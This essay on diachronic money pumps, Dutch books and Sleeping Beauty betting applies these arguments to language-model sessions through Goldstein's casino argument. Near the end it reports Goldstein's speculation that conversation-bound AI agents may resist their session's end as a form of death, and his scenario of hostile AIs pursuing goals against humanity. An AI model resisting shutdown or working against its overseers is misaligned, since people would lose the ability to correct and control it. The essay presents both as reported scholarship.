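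Critics of backward induction reply that the owner's reasoning assumes she will choose well even in situations that she could reach only by choosing badly. Someone who has just made a foolish choice might reasonably doubt that her next one will be sensible. If the owner can't assume that she will choose well, the prediction that she will accept every offer no longer follows.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes this difficulty, which Rabinowicz still thought unavoidable in 2014. The owner again starts with A, and she knows the trader's three offers in advance. The trader leaves for good as soon as she accepts one.

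1. She pays 1 and keeps A.
2. She swaps A for B at no charge.
3. She swaps A for C at no charge.

The decision tree is a single line with three forks. At each fork, accepting ends the sequence, and refusing leads to the next offer. If the trader refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing.

The owner would accept C if offered it, because she prefers C to A. If she refused B, she would therefore end up with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. So if she refused to pay, she would end up with B. She prefers A to B by enough to pay 1 to keep A, so she pays at once. The payment only gets rid of a trader whose later offers she would have accepted.

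This argument doesn't require her to trust herself after a foolish choice. Suppose refusing to pay were reasonable. She would then still trust herself when offered B. If refusing B were also reasonable, she would go on to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B isn't reasonable, and she would take B. Since she prefers paying for A to having B, refusing to pay isn't reasonable either.

The payment can be large. Suppose the owner's preferences stay circular when prices differ by one cent, however much she would already be paying. The trader can then prepare a very long series of offers that goes round the circle repeatedly, with the price falling by a cent at each step. By the same reasoning, she accepts the first offer and pays slightly more than a million dollars to keep what she had. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question of whether this shows that she is irrational to another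 paper.

### Keeping to a plan

The owner would keep A without paying if she could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then refuse them. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person adopts a plan and carries it out, even where she would have acted differently without it. In McClennen's account, the plan has authority because it is a reasonable compromise that benefits all her earlier and later selves. Rabinowicz treats resolute choice as a more realistic version of unified decision-making, since the resolute person could still abandon her plan but doesn't.

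Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He considers six versions and rejects each as an answer to money-pump arguments. If the owner keeps to her plan, she will eventually have to choose between A and C, and she prefers C. If the plan leads her to act against this preference, she acts irrationally, because the plan no longer serves any purpose she has at that moment. If the plan instead changes her preferences so that she prefers A to C, she escapes the pump by giving up the circular preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. She also cannot simply decide that she is now unable to accept C. If she can bind herself in advance, like Odysseus at the mast, that is an extra option which the original story did not include, and using it may cost more than the trader charges.

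She might also come to value keeping to plans for its own sake, and so prefer "A, as planned" to "C, against the plan". Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and having made it is not in itself a reason to follow it.

Defenders of resolute choice can say that this begs the question, since they deny that a past plan stops mattering once its alternatives are gone. Still, Gustafsson's case is strong against a lone trader who has only her own resolve to hold her to the plan. It doesn't count against a plan that somebody else enforces. A shop assistant may be tempted by a customer's offer but refuse it because the manager has fixed the prices. Such outside enforcement is one of Gustafsson's extra options, and a firm often has it when a single customer does not.

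### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi held that only books offered at a single time show that someone is irrational. If a bookie offers three bets at once, a bettor who accepts them all has rejected a better option, because refusing them all would have left her better off whatever happened. When the bets come one after another, she never gets a single choice between accepting them all and refusing them all. On Monday Dora can accept or refuse Monday's tickets, but she can only predict what she will do on Tuesday. As Levi saw it, she pays a tax on her opinions, and reason doesn't require her to avoid it. He compared someone who changes her preferences to escape the tax with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

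Levi objected to circular preferences without relying on a money pump. He argued that someone with them cannot choose sensibly when offered A, B and C together, because for each option there is another she prefers. Rabinowicz answers that she may still find one of them worth choosing, and he calls a circle of this kind benign.

On the timing of the bets, Rabinowicz replies that we can change the story so that Dora could settle all three bets on Monday but doesn't. She could then refuse all three, just as someone who considers three simultaneous bets one by one could. Levi answered that her mistake is then the piecemeal deliberation itself, because a rational person does not ignore options she knows she has. If he is right, no book made of several bets is evidence against anyone's credences, whatever the timing, because the fault always lies in the method of deciding.

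Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since people ignore most of their options most of the time. He sets only two conditions on the options someone considers. They must cover every possibility, and if some available option is better than one of them whatever happens, they must include at least one such better option. Dora meets the first condition because, when she looks at one ticket, she can either buy it or not buy it. She meets the second because there is at least one outcome in which refusing everything is no better than buying that ticket.

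Gustafsson answers a version of Levi's objection differently. He agrees that the owner's first payment is reasonable, given her preferences. In his view, the argument counts against the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents her from counting on keeping A for free. Yair Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that a money pump with simultaneous offers faces objections parallel to those against the ordinary pump, so making the offers all at once does not rescue the argument.

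Rabinowicz ranks the arguments in the opposite order from Levi. He thinks bets spread over time make the stronger case, because people have to leave tomorrow's decisions until tomorrow. To judge simultaneous bets separately, a bettor would have to ignore offers that are in front of her.

An example he takes from Adam Elga shows how much it matters whether a bettor considers each offer separately. The bettor has no precise credence that a coin will land heads, only a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and she judges each bet by its worst expected result within the range. One ticket pays 25 for heads, another pays 25 for tails, and each costs 10. Each ticket alone has a worst expected result of 0.2 × 25 − 10 = −5, so she refuses it. The two together cost 20 and are certain to return 25. If the offers come in sequence and she looks ahead, she buys both, knowing that after buying one ticket she will want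 the other to secure the gain of 5. If they come at the same moment and she considers each without regard to the other, she buys neither.

This kind of blindness, which Rabinowicz regards as a theoretical construct, is ordinary for a language model. Two customers can make the two offers to the same model at the same moment, and neither instance can see the other's offer. His ranking therefore depends on how people are made and doesn't apply to AI sessions, where simultaneous decisions are as separate as successive ones.

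### The complaint about memory

Many readers object that the victim of a money pump seems to have no memory. A normal person would recall that she started with A, notice that the seller was selling it back to her, and refuse. This objection targets Gustafsson's assumption of Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. On this principle, what the victim remembers about options she no longer has makes no difference to what she should choose.

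But the principle allows her to remember everything. In the simple pump, an owner who holds B and can pay 1 for A may remember that she once had A for free. She can no longer get A for free, so its loss is a sunk cost. Gustafsson asks why this memory should make her prefer B to A, when without it she would have paid for A.

The pump in which the owner pays at the start is a better answer, because she loses her money at the first offer, before there is anything to remember. Suppose her policy is never to pay for something she already owned. She refuses to pay, then swaps A for B at the next offer, since otherwise she would end up with C. Nobody has pumped her, but she holds B and would rather have paid 1 and kept A. She avoids this result only if her policy also governs the later offers, which is resolute choice again.

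Memory alone is therefore not the safeguard. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about any causal link between one choice and the next. Remembering Monday's purchase might lead Dora to refuse on Tuesday, but it might equally encourage her to carry on. What protects her is a decision that covers the whole series. Memory makes such a decision easier to carry out, which is why the complaint has some force against stories about ordinary people, who can usually remember a plan. It has none against a stateless model, which cannot carry a plan from one session to the next unless somebody writes it into both. (A person who really forgets between bets raises a further problem, because forgetting can change what she ought to believe.)

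### Reason at a moment

A more radical response is to deny that rationality requires a person's attitudes to fit together over time. Hedden defends this view in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He claims that the attitudes someone ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times, and that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times matter in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

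Hedden's opening example compares a physicist called Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without new evidence, with a conference hall full of physicists who defend a dozen interpretations between them. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden argues that the physicists may reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. Frank changes his mind while his evidence stays the same, so at some point he must believe something it doesn't support. On this view, the physicists would also have to agree if they all had the same evidence.

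Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. But we can know what each duplicate should believe without settling that, as long as we know what evidence each has. Hedden concludes that the rules of rationality should not mention who is the same person as whom. He adds that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, argues that strong analogies with ethical theories support theories of this type.

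On this view, a loss spread over time need not show any irrationality. Dora's purchases on Monday and her sale on Tuesday were each sensible given her credences that day. If she made a mistake, it was becoming gloomy without evidence, which would have been a mistake even if she had never traded with a bookie. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view in this way to reject arguments from Dutch books over time. He holds that a person at different times is, in principle, no more a single decision-maker than several different people are.

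Gustafsson reports that Hedden compares the pumped trader to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither player is irrational, so perhaps the trader's earlier and later selves aren't either. Gustafsson objects that the players get into trouble because they want different things. The trader has the same preferences throughout the pump, and each later self knows what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no difficulty coordinating. Separate AI sessions fall between the two cases, because instances that run on the same weights may want much the same things, but none of them knows what the others have done.

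Other critics argue that some requirements extend over time. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski proposes that rational norms govern mental processes, such as a train of reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not rule out such norms. Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) for at least one norm that extends over time, which requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. For instance, someone who has decided to visit her sister in May must at some point choose a train. Both proposals are plausible for a person and could apply to a model within one long session, but they hardly apply to two sessions, which share neither a train of reasoning nor a plan.

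Hedden would still require two instances with the same evidence to have the same beliefs, if they have beliefs at all. A model that quotes 60 for a ticket in one session and 40 in another, on identical information, has therefore made a mistake in at least one of them. This requirement would apply equally to two strangers, and it does not depend on the instances' shared weights or the bookie's profit.

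### Divided decisions and an undivided purse

The dispute over time-slices concerns blame, not who loses the money. Even if Monday's Dora and Tuesday's Dora each chose well, Dora will have 1 less to spend on Wednesday. She bears the loss because both decisions drew on the same money, which she still has to live on.

Money pumps and Dutch books that unfold over time therefore involve separate decisions whose gains and losses all fall on one person. If Dora could decide on all the bets together, she would refuse the package. If different people paid for Monday's and Tuesday's bets, as Ann and Bob did, nobody would face a sure loss.

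Sessions with a stateless model divide decisions more thoroughly than a human life does. Dora can foresee her gloom and ask a friend to hold her money on Tuesday. An instance can't leave instructions for the next one, and other instances may be quoting prices at the same moment. Whether the trades draw on one purse depends on who settles them. If each user covers the trades in their own session, the purses are as separate as Ann's and Bob's, and a trader who profits from the contradictions takes a little from people who may never hear of one another. If the operator's account covers every session, the one purse belongs to a company that made none of the individual decisions. Rabinowicz's advice then applies to the company. It chose to decide piecemeal by letting separate sessions trade on its account, so it has a reason to make their prices agree or to fix the prices itself beforehand.

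## A sleeper who bets and forgets

Dora remembers Monday when the bookie comes back on Tuesday, but the bettor in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000, wakes on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. When someone offers her a bet, she can't tell whether she has already accepted the same one.

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking seems the same to her, and she knows the procedure beforehand. When she wakes, what credence should she have that the coin landed heads?

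Elga's answer is 1/3. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday look alike to her, so she should think them equally likely. If the researchers told her that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since they could just as well toss the coin after Monday's waking. The three possible wakings therefore have probability 1/3 each, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads.

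David Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she has learned nothing about the coin since. She always knew that she would wake at least once. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains an awkward consequence of Lewis's version. Lewis divides the 1/2 for tails into 1/4 for each day. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Briggs avoids this by giving halfers a rule under which learning the day does not change Beauty's credence in heads.

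### The bets

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, grants that the argument for 1/2 looks stronger at first, but offers a Dutch book against it. On Sunday, Beauty stakes 15 at even odds on tails. Each time she wakes, she stakes 10 at even odds on heads. Both bets are fair to someone whose credence in heads is always 1/2, and the bookie can add a few pence to each to give her a reason to accept.

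| Coin | Sunday's bet on tails | Monday's bet on heads | Tuesday's bet on heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | no waking | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

A thirder seems to avoid the loss, because on waking she values the bet on heads at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.33, and turns it down.

The book is fair only if Beauty knows when the bookie will make his offers. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which the bookie offers the second bet only on Monday. Briggs, following Hitchcock, points out that Beauty could then infer from the bookie's arrival that it was Monday, return to a credence of 1/2, and refuse the bet. If he came on Tuesday as well, she would make a profit on tails. Halpern's bookie can be sure of winning only by misleading her. Hitchcock's bookie avoids this by sleeping when Beauty does and taking the same drug. He wakes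 with her and makes the same offer each time, without knowing whether he has made it before.

### Copies with separate purses

In a variant of this case, if the coin lands tails, the researchers copy Beauty instead of waking her twice, and both she and the copy wake on Monday. They have the same memories of Sunday, and neither can tell whether she is the copy. Each pays for her own bets with her own money, and the original keeps the Sunday bet. This variant is an illustration and not part of Hitchcock's argument, but the arithmetic below uses his stakes.

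| Coin | Original: Sunday's bet | Original: waking bet | Original's total | Copy's total | Both purses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | −5 | no copy | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 | +5 | −10 | −5 |

The original may win 5 or lose 5, which is an ordinary gamble. The guaranteed loss of 5 appears only in the last column, which is not any one person's result. As with Ann and Bob, that loss would matter if the two women pooled their money.

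The copy always loses her 10, since she exists only on tails, but this doesn't make her an exception. She accepts the bet only because she doesn't know that she is the copy, so, like the buyer of the faulty car, she has made no mistake in reasoning. Her loss of 10 also differs from the bookie's profit of 5.

Briggs mentions a reason why the original and her copy might care about each other. Elga argued in 2004 that someone who learns that she has exact duplicates should be very confident that she is one of them, and it would follow that she should be highly concerned for their welfare. This concern depends on her not knowing which one she is. Once the original finds the Sunday ticket in her pocket, she knows that the copy's losses fall on someone else, and she would need another reason to care about them.

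Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, uses another of Elga's stories to distinguish duplicates from a person who wakes twice. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the Moon. He learns that there may be a brain in a laboratory that has exactly his experiences, and that its keepers will torture it unless he gives up. Given an even chance that the brain is working, Rees puts Dr Evil's credence that he is the brain at 1/4. He can't be both Dr Evil and the brain, so Rees sees no reason for him to bet at odds that differ from his credences. But if the coin lands tails, Beauty lives through both wakings and expects to pay twice. If the researchers woke her nine times on tails, Rees says, she should demand odds of nine to one before betting on heads.

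### Choosing for every waking

Rees's view builds on Bradley and Leitgeb's reply to Hitchcock, *When betting odds and credences come apart* (2006). They deny that Beauty's credence must match the odds she would accept, so a halfer can refuse an even bet on heads. In *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (2008), Draper and Pust find this criticism unconvincing, but they have other worries about Hitchcock's argument and construct a different Dutch book in favour of 1/3.

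Whether a halfer should refuse depends on how she counts the effects of her choice. Under *causal decision theory*, she considers only what her choice causes. Accepting the bet now cannot change what she does at the other waking, so she is choosing between an even bet and no bet. The even bet's value is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0, so the bookie's few pence are enough to make her accept.

Under *evidential decision theory*, she judges a choice by what she would expect to be true if she made it. She is in the same state of mind at every waking, so if she accepts now, she can be sure that on tails she accepts both times. The bet is then worth 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5, and she refuses. (Briggs's thesis gives about −10, which is the result for a thirder.) According to Briggs, Frank Arntzenius had already made this point in 2002. He compared Beauty's two wakings to the players in a prisoner's dilemma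 and noted that she accepts such bets only if she is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist.

Briggs adds a second book, which guarantees a loss for thirders who follow evidential decision theory. On Sunday, Beauty stakes 15 at even odds on heads. At each waking, she accepts a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. On heads she wins 15 and loses 20, and on tails she loses 15 and wins 5 twice, so she loses 5 either way. The table shows what the waking bet in each book is worth to her, leaving out the few pence.

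| Beauty's credence and way of deciding | Bet in Hitchcock's book | Bet in Briggs's book |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, causal | 0, accepts | −7.50, refuses |
| 1/2, evidential | −5, refuses | −5, refuses |
| 1/3, causal | −3.33, refuses | −3.33, refuses |
| 1/3, evidential | −10, refuses | 0, accepts |

A halfer who decides causally ignores the second bet she would make if the coin lands tails, while a thirder who decides evidentially counts it twice, once in her credence and once in the stake. Briggs proves that a halfer who decides evidentially and a thirder who decides causally are both safe from any Dutch book, provided that Beauty bets the same way at all wakings she cannot tell apart and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. Both accept a bet exactly when its payoffs, each multiplied by its Sunday probability and by the number of wakings at which she would receive it,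 have a positive sum.

Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers, and finds a similar split between 1/3 and 1/2 when measuring accuracy with the Brier score. A credence of 1/3 in heads gives the best expected score if Beauty's errors at both tails wakings count in full, and 1/2 does if they are averaged.

Briggs also finds a weak reason to prefer the causal pairing, in a story by Michael Titelbaum. A friend rolls a die and leaves a red or blue sheet of paper by Beauty's bed. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the order is reversed. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll. Three combinations of coin and roll remain, and only one includes heads, so even by the halfers' rule her credence in heads is now 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw blue. Yet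 the colour of the paper should give her no evidence about the coin.

Later papers attack both of the safe pairings by changing the experiment. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a book against thirders who use causal decision theory, and blames the theory for giving weight to outcomes the agent knows are impossible. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one against evidential decision theorists, whether halfers or thirders. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, denies that these books settle anything about rationality, at least for halfers. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should maximize the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings, which makes her a thirder. The argument suits a woman whose wealth carries over from one waking to the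 next, but not copies who each have their own money.

### When the deciders are different people

Knowing that they will choose alike is not enough to make the copies refuse Hitchcock's bet. Suppose Beauty is a halfer and cares only about her own purse. If she accepts, she wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails, whichever woman she is. The other woman bets from a different purse, so the bet is still worth 0 to Beauty. It is worth −5 only if she also counts the other woman's loss. Armstrong (2011) proposes an "Anthropic Decision Theory", in which agents choose as if their decisions were linked. He claims only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

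In *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010), the deciders are three different people from the start. In the dark, each player gets a white or a black hat at random. The chance that the hats include both colours is 3/4, so a player will pay 3 for a ticket that returns 4 if they do. When the lights come on, the players can see one another's hats but not their own. At least one of them sees two hats of the same colour, and her credence that the hats include both colours drops to 1/2. She is then willing to sell the bookie an identical ticket for 2, and the group has lost 1.

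Bovens and Rabinowicz say that this would not be too worrying if each player cared only about her own winnings, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but would be if all the players were trying to maximise the group's winnings. They show that players who care about the group will not sell. Suppose a player sees two matching hats and expects the others to sell whenever they see a match. If all three hats match, one of the others will sell the ticket anyway, and the group gains 2 without her. If her hat is different, she is the only one who would sell, and by not selling she saves the group 2. Before the lights come on, the expected value to the group of selling whenever one sees a match is 3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1. Each player can work this out without speaking to the others.

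Rees thinks it makes no difference whether the players share a bankroll, and for this game he has a point. The bookie buys only one ticket, so when all three players offer to sell, each has a one-in-three chance of selling. A selfish player who expects the others to offer can therefore expect 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × 1/3 × 2, or about −0.67, from offering too, and should also hold back. But both copies of Beauty get their bets, so a selfish copy does not have this reason to refuse.

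### Two sessions with one prompt

Two sessions in which a stateless model receives the same prompt resemble Beauty's two wakings, because the same weights process the same text both times. Briggs expects Beauty to bet the same way at each waking because she has the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding. This reasoning applies fairly well to the two sessions.

But because replies are partly random, the two answers may differ. Suppose a bettor thinks she will accept at the other waking with probability q if she accepts now, and with probability r if she refuses now. For a halfer who decides evidentially and counts both purses, accepting rather than refusing is worth −5 × (q − r). This is −5 if the two choices always match, −2 if q is 0.9 and r is 0.5, and 0 if her choice is no evidence about the other one. An operator whose account pays for all the bets can ignore this calculation. If the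 model accepts a fraction p of them, the waking bets are worth −5p on average, however closely the answers match, so the best value for p is zero.

An instance also usually knows much less than Beauty does. She knows how many wakings to expect and what the bookie will offer at each. She could even decide on Sunday evening to refuse every later bet, and then carry out the plan because she remembers it. An instance knows about other sessions and their offers only if somebody has put this in its prompt. Otherwise it can't work out that a bet is worth −5, and a customer who profits by opening a second session is more like Halpern's bookie than Hitchcock's. His profit doesn't show that the instance reasoned badly.

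The greatest difference between Beauty and the two instances comes after the bets. When the experiment ends, Beauty wakes for good with 5 less in her only purse. She bears that loss even though she can't remember it. Neither instance goes on to a later conversation in which it has both results. Only the operator's account is short by 5, and only if it paid for all the bets.

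## One language model in a casino game, one question per session

Sleeping Beauty's bets need some adapting to fit a language model, but Goldstein designed the game in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* for large language models (LLMs). He argues that a model that answers related questions in separate sessions will contradict itself, and that a trader can turn the contradictions into a sure profit. He attributes the contradictions to the way these models choose their words, so he doesn't expect larger models to avoid them.

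### The likeliest answer

Chat software can choose a model's next word in two ways. Greedy selection always picks the most probable word. Sampling, which is roughly what ChatGPT does, picks at random, with more probable words coming up more often. Goldstein argues that either method can turn consistent probabilities into inconsistent answers.

Suppose A and B cannot both be true. Asked whether A is true, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6, and it does the same for B. Asked whether A or B is true, it gives "yes" 0.8. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But greedy selection produces "no", "no" and "yes", which cannot all be correct. Some philosophers would tolerate this, because they think people may assert whatever answer they find most likely, even if it isn't very likely. Goldstein doesn't try to refute them, but he thinks this defense fails once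 the answers are prices at which the model trades.

To name a price, the model has to state a probability, and it may be unsure which. Goldstein imagines a model that divides its confidence among three hypotheses about A and B.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

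Each hypothesis is consistent. When someone asks how likely A is, "30%" has a probability of 0.4, against 0.3 each for "10%" and "20%", so greedy selection produces 30%. For B it produces 40%. For "A or B", the second and third hypotheses both imply 30%, and their combined 0.6 exceeds the 0.4 for 70%. The model therefore states 30%, 40% and 30%, but the last figure should be 70%. This happens because the second and third hypotheses give different answers for A and for B, so their probabilities combine only for "A or B".

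A person unsure which of the three hypotheses was true would normally take a weighted average of their probabilities. That gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

### Three sessions and three budgets

In Goldstein's prompt, the model has 1000 dollars to spend in a casino, where it can buy and sell bets that pay 100 dollars if some claim X is true. It must name the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling. Under the prompt's rules, an extra dollar is worth the same however many the player already has. One session gets the prompt with A in place of X, a second with B, and a third with "A or B". A model with the probabilities above quotes 30, 40 and 30 dollars. The casino sells it the first two bets and buys the third from it.

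| What is true | Session 1: buys A for 30 | Session 2: buys B for 40 | Session 3: sells "A or B" for 30 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +70 | −40 | −70 | −40 |
| B | −30 | +60 | −70 | −40 |
| Neither | −30 | −40 | +30 | −40 |

Goldstein concludes that the model is sure to lose 40 dollars, but no single session is sure to lose anything, and exactly one of the three finishes richer whatever happens. Each session's prompt gives it 1000 dollars, so if A is true the sessions end with 1070, 960 and 930. Their combined total falls from 3000 to 2960, but only the casino's books record that total. Each session also made a bet that was fair by its own estimate, as Ann and Bob did when they bet on the weather.

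The budgets are only text, so nobody can spend the $1,070 after the session ends. Only the researcher who typed the three prompts has seen all three answers.

Goldstein mentions a version with a real victim, in which somebody buys bets according to the model's verdicts. He notes that researchers who build forecasting systems from language models put each question to the model separately. If a gambler collects three prices this way and trades at them with her own money, she bears the combined result of the table's three columns, a loss of 40 dollars.

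Random choice makes the model even less coherent, according to Goldstein, because it can then contradict itself on a single question. The model may quote 10 for A in one session and 30 in the next, so the casino can buy at 10 and sell at 30 without asking about B. But the average quotes under sampling are coherent, at 21 for A, 25 for B and 46 for "A or B", so a casino that decided beforehand to sell A and B and buy "A or B" would on average make nothing. It has to see all three quotes before it chooses which bets to buy and which to sell. If it does, its average profit with these numbers is about 20 dollars, though about one time in six it can't make a profit.

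### How far "never" goes

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different strings of words fit together as the words' meanings require, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence. It also assumes that the model is unsure enough, because if one hypothesis had more than half of the model's confidence, greedy selection would follow it on every question and the answers would agree.

Goldstein considers giving up each assumption. A model could first settle its answers on A and on B, then make its answer on "A or B" match them, but this would make its text predictions less accurate, and training rewards accuracy. Or it could average the hypotheses internally and put nearly all its probability on the answer "21%". Goldstein thinks this is unlikely because training penalises extreme predictions and people's statements about likelihood vary as much as their other statements.

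This second reply is the weak point of the argument. Models can be nearly certain of an answer when the question has a definite one, as a simple sum does, and an average is a sum. Developers also keep training a model after it has learned to predict text, and they could reward consistent prices. So "never" is too strong. Goldstein establishes that a model's answers can be inconsistent even when the probabilities behind them are consistent, and that the inconsistency needn't come from noise or carelessness.

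*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives another reason to doubt the first assumption. Someone with coherent beliefs gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A language model's probabilities for all the strings it might produce sum to 1, so it cannot give 1 to each of many different sentences. Asher and Bhar conclude that models are bound to make logical errors and will place "pathological bets". Goldstein avoids part of this problem by comparing only the affirmative and negative answers to a question. If Asher and Bhar are right about the rest, real models are incoherent even before they choose any words, which gives a trader more incoherence to exploit.

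### A cycle of preferences

Goldstein's second example has three actions, A, B and C. Each session must choose between two of them. The model making these choices divides its probability between four rankings.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |

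A ranks above B with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, B above C with 0.6, and C above A with 0.6. (Goldstein's text at one point mistakenly gives 0.8 for A over B, but his table gives 0.6.) Under greedy selection the model therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, although every ranking in the table is consistent. Majority voting can produce the same circular preferences in a committee whose members each have consistent rankings.

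Goldstein then asks whether the model would pay a small price to have A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. It answers yes each time, and he concludes that it is guaranteed to lose money. If the answers are sampled, all three would be yes only about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216), but a trader can keep opening sessions until he gets a yes to each question.

But separate sessions cannot complete the circle, just as the three strangers who each owned one A could not. The sessions would need to share both goods and money, and Goldstein's prompt provides for neither.

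### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

The incoherence depends on asking each question in a new session. If the casino asks all three in one session, the model has its first two answers in context when it answers the third. A model that is certain of the laws of probability and has already quoted 30 for A and 40 for B must then quote 70 for "A or B". The casino spends 70 to collect 70 and makes no profit. Goldstein says only that using one session removes the obstacle to coherence in principle, since a weak model may still get the sum wrong.

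Goldstein distinguishes two senses in which a language model might be an agent. The *agent of the model* would be a single agent behind every session, whose beliefs and desires show in all its answers. An *agent of the context* exists for one session only and forms its opinions during the conversation ("context" means the text the model is working from). He thinks his results are strong evidence against the first but compatible with the second. He also cites a 2023 proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a model is a role-playing device, which takes on different characters in different conversations and has no fixed psychology underneath.

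An agent of the context that sticks to its first answers resembles a resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan even when her preferences favour something else. Goldstein leaves open whether the agent's early answers give it coherent preferences or override incoherent ones.

Someone who pays for several sessions can lose money even if each session is coherent. One session may open with 30 for A and go on to 40 and 70, while another opens with 10 and goes on to 20 and 30. Both are coherent, but a trader can profit from the difference between them, as the bookie did with Ann and Bob.

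### Who could own the thousand dollars

Treating the weights as the account holder would be strange, because many firms run the same weights at once and one firm's winnings would offset another's losses. It is also doubtful that the weights have any standards by which they could do badly. Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour is coherent enough for beliefs and desires to explain it. People are inconsistent too, but Goldstein thinks we can explain most of what they do as the pursuit of what they value, with particular biases getting in the way. He sees no such pursuit in a language model's answers, because he thinks the probabilities of words explain them completely.

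The probabilities inside a model might be coherent even though its answers aren't. Goldstein replies that, unlike beliefs, these probabilities don't lead to action through anything the model wants. He also imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can act only by setting the probabilities of its next words. This person would also give the casino incoherent prices, but might not care about casino dollars, in which case losing 40 of them would do the person no harm.

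An agent of the context is a better candidate for wanting things, and it resembles the entity Chalmers describes, which is tied to one conversation. By the standard in the casino prompt, it does worse if it ends with 930 dollars than with 1070. It could own money only if somebody opened an account for it, and it would have little time to spend it. Goldstein suggests that such agents may resist the end of their conversation, "considering it a form of death", because the next session will run on the same weights but may have very different goals. An agent with that attitude has no reason to care what the next session loses.

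An operator can put the same character into every session, such as a shop assistant with a fixed name and manner. Andrews (2026) recommends something similar for testing in *Revealed Rationality*. A coherence test treats a set of answers as the answers of one agent, but it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree, so he advises researchers to give the model a fixed role and look for contradictions within it. When a recurring character has access to money, its sessions are like temporary workers who fill the same job in turn, and the money belongs to their employer. If the character is described as wanting the shop to prosper, its sessions share that interest, and each would have reason to regret their combined loss if it knew about it. But they cannot consult one another, just as the law bars the billionaire in Easwaran and Stern's example from coordinating with the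 congressman he supports.

### Money pumps against hostile AIs

Goldstein suggests humanity could use the fault to defend itself. He imagines that by 2040 language models outperform people at everything, control large resources throughout the economy, and begin to pursue goals that conflict with ours. People could then repeatedly offer them circular trades to reduce the resources they control. He adds that at first it might not matter whether the AIs knew they were exploitable, as long as they acted by choosing words in the usual way.

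If each session has its own money, the trader cannot choose which one he weakens. The casino takes 40 dollars from three sessions together, but one of them gains money, 70 dollars if A is true. If that session is the hostile agent, the defenders have paid it. Exploiting a cycle of preferences doesn't solve this problem, because sessions with separate goods cannot complete the cycle.

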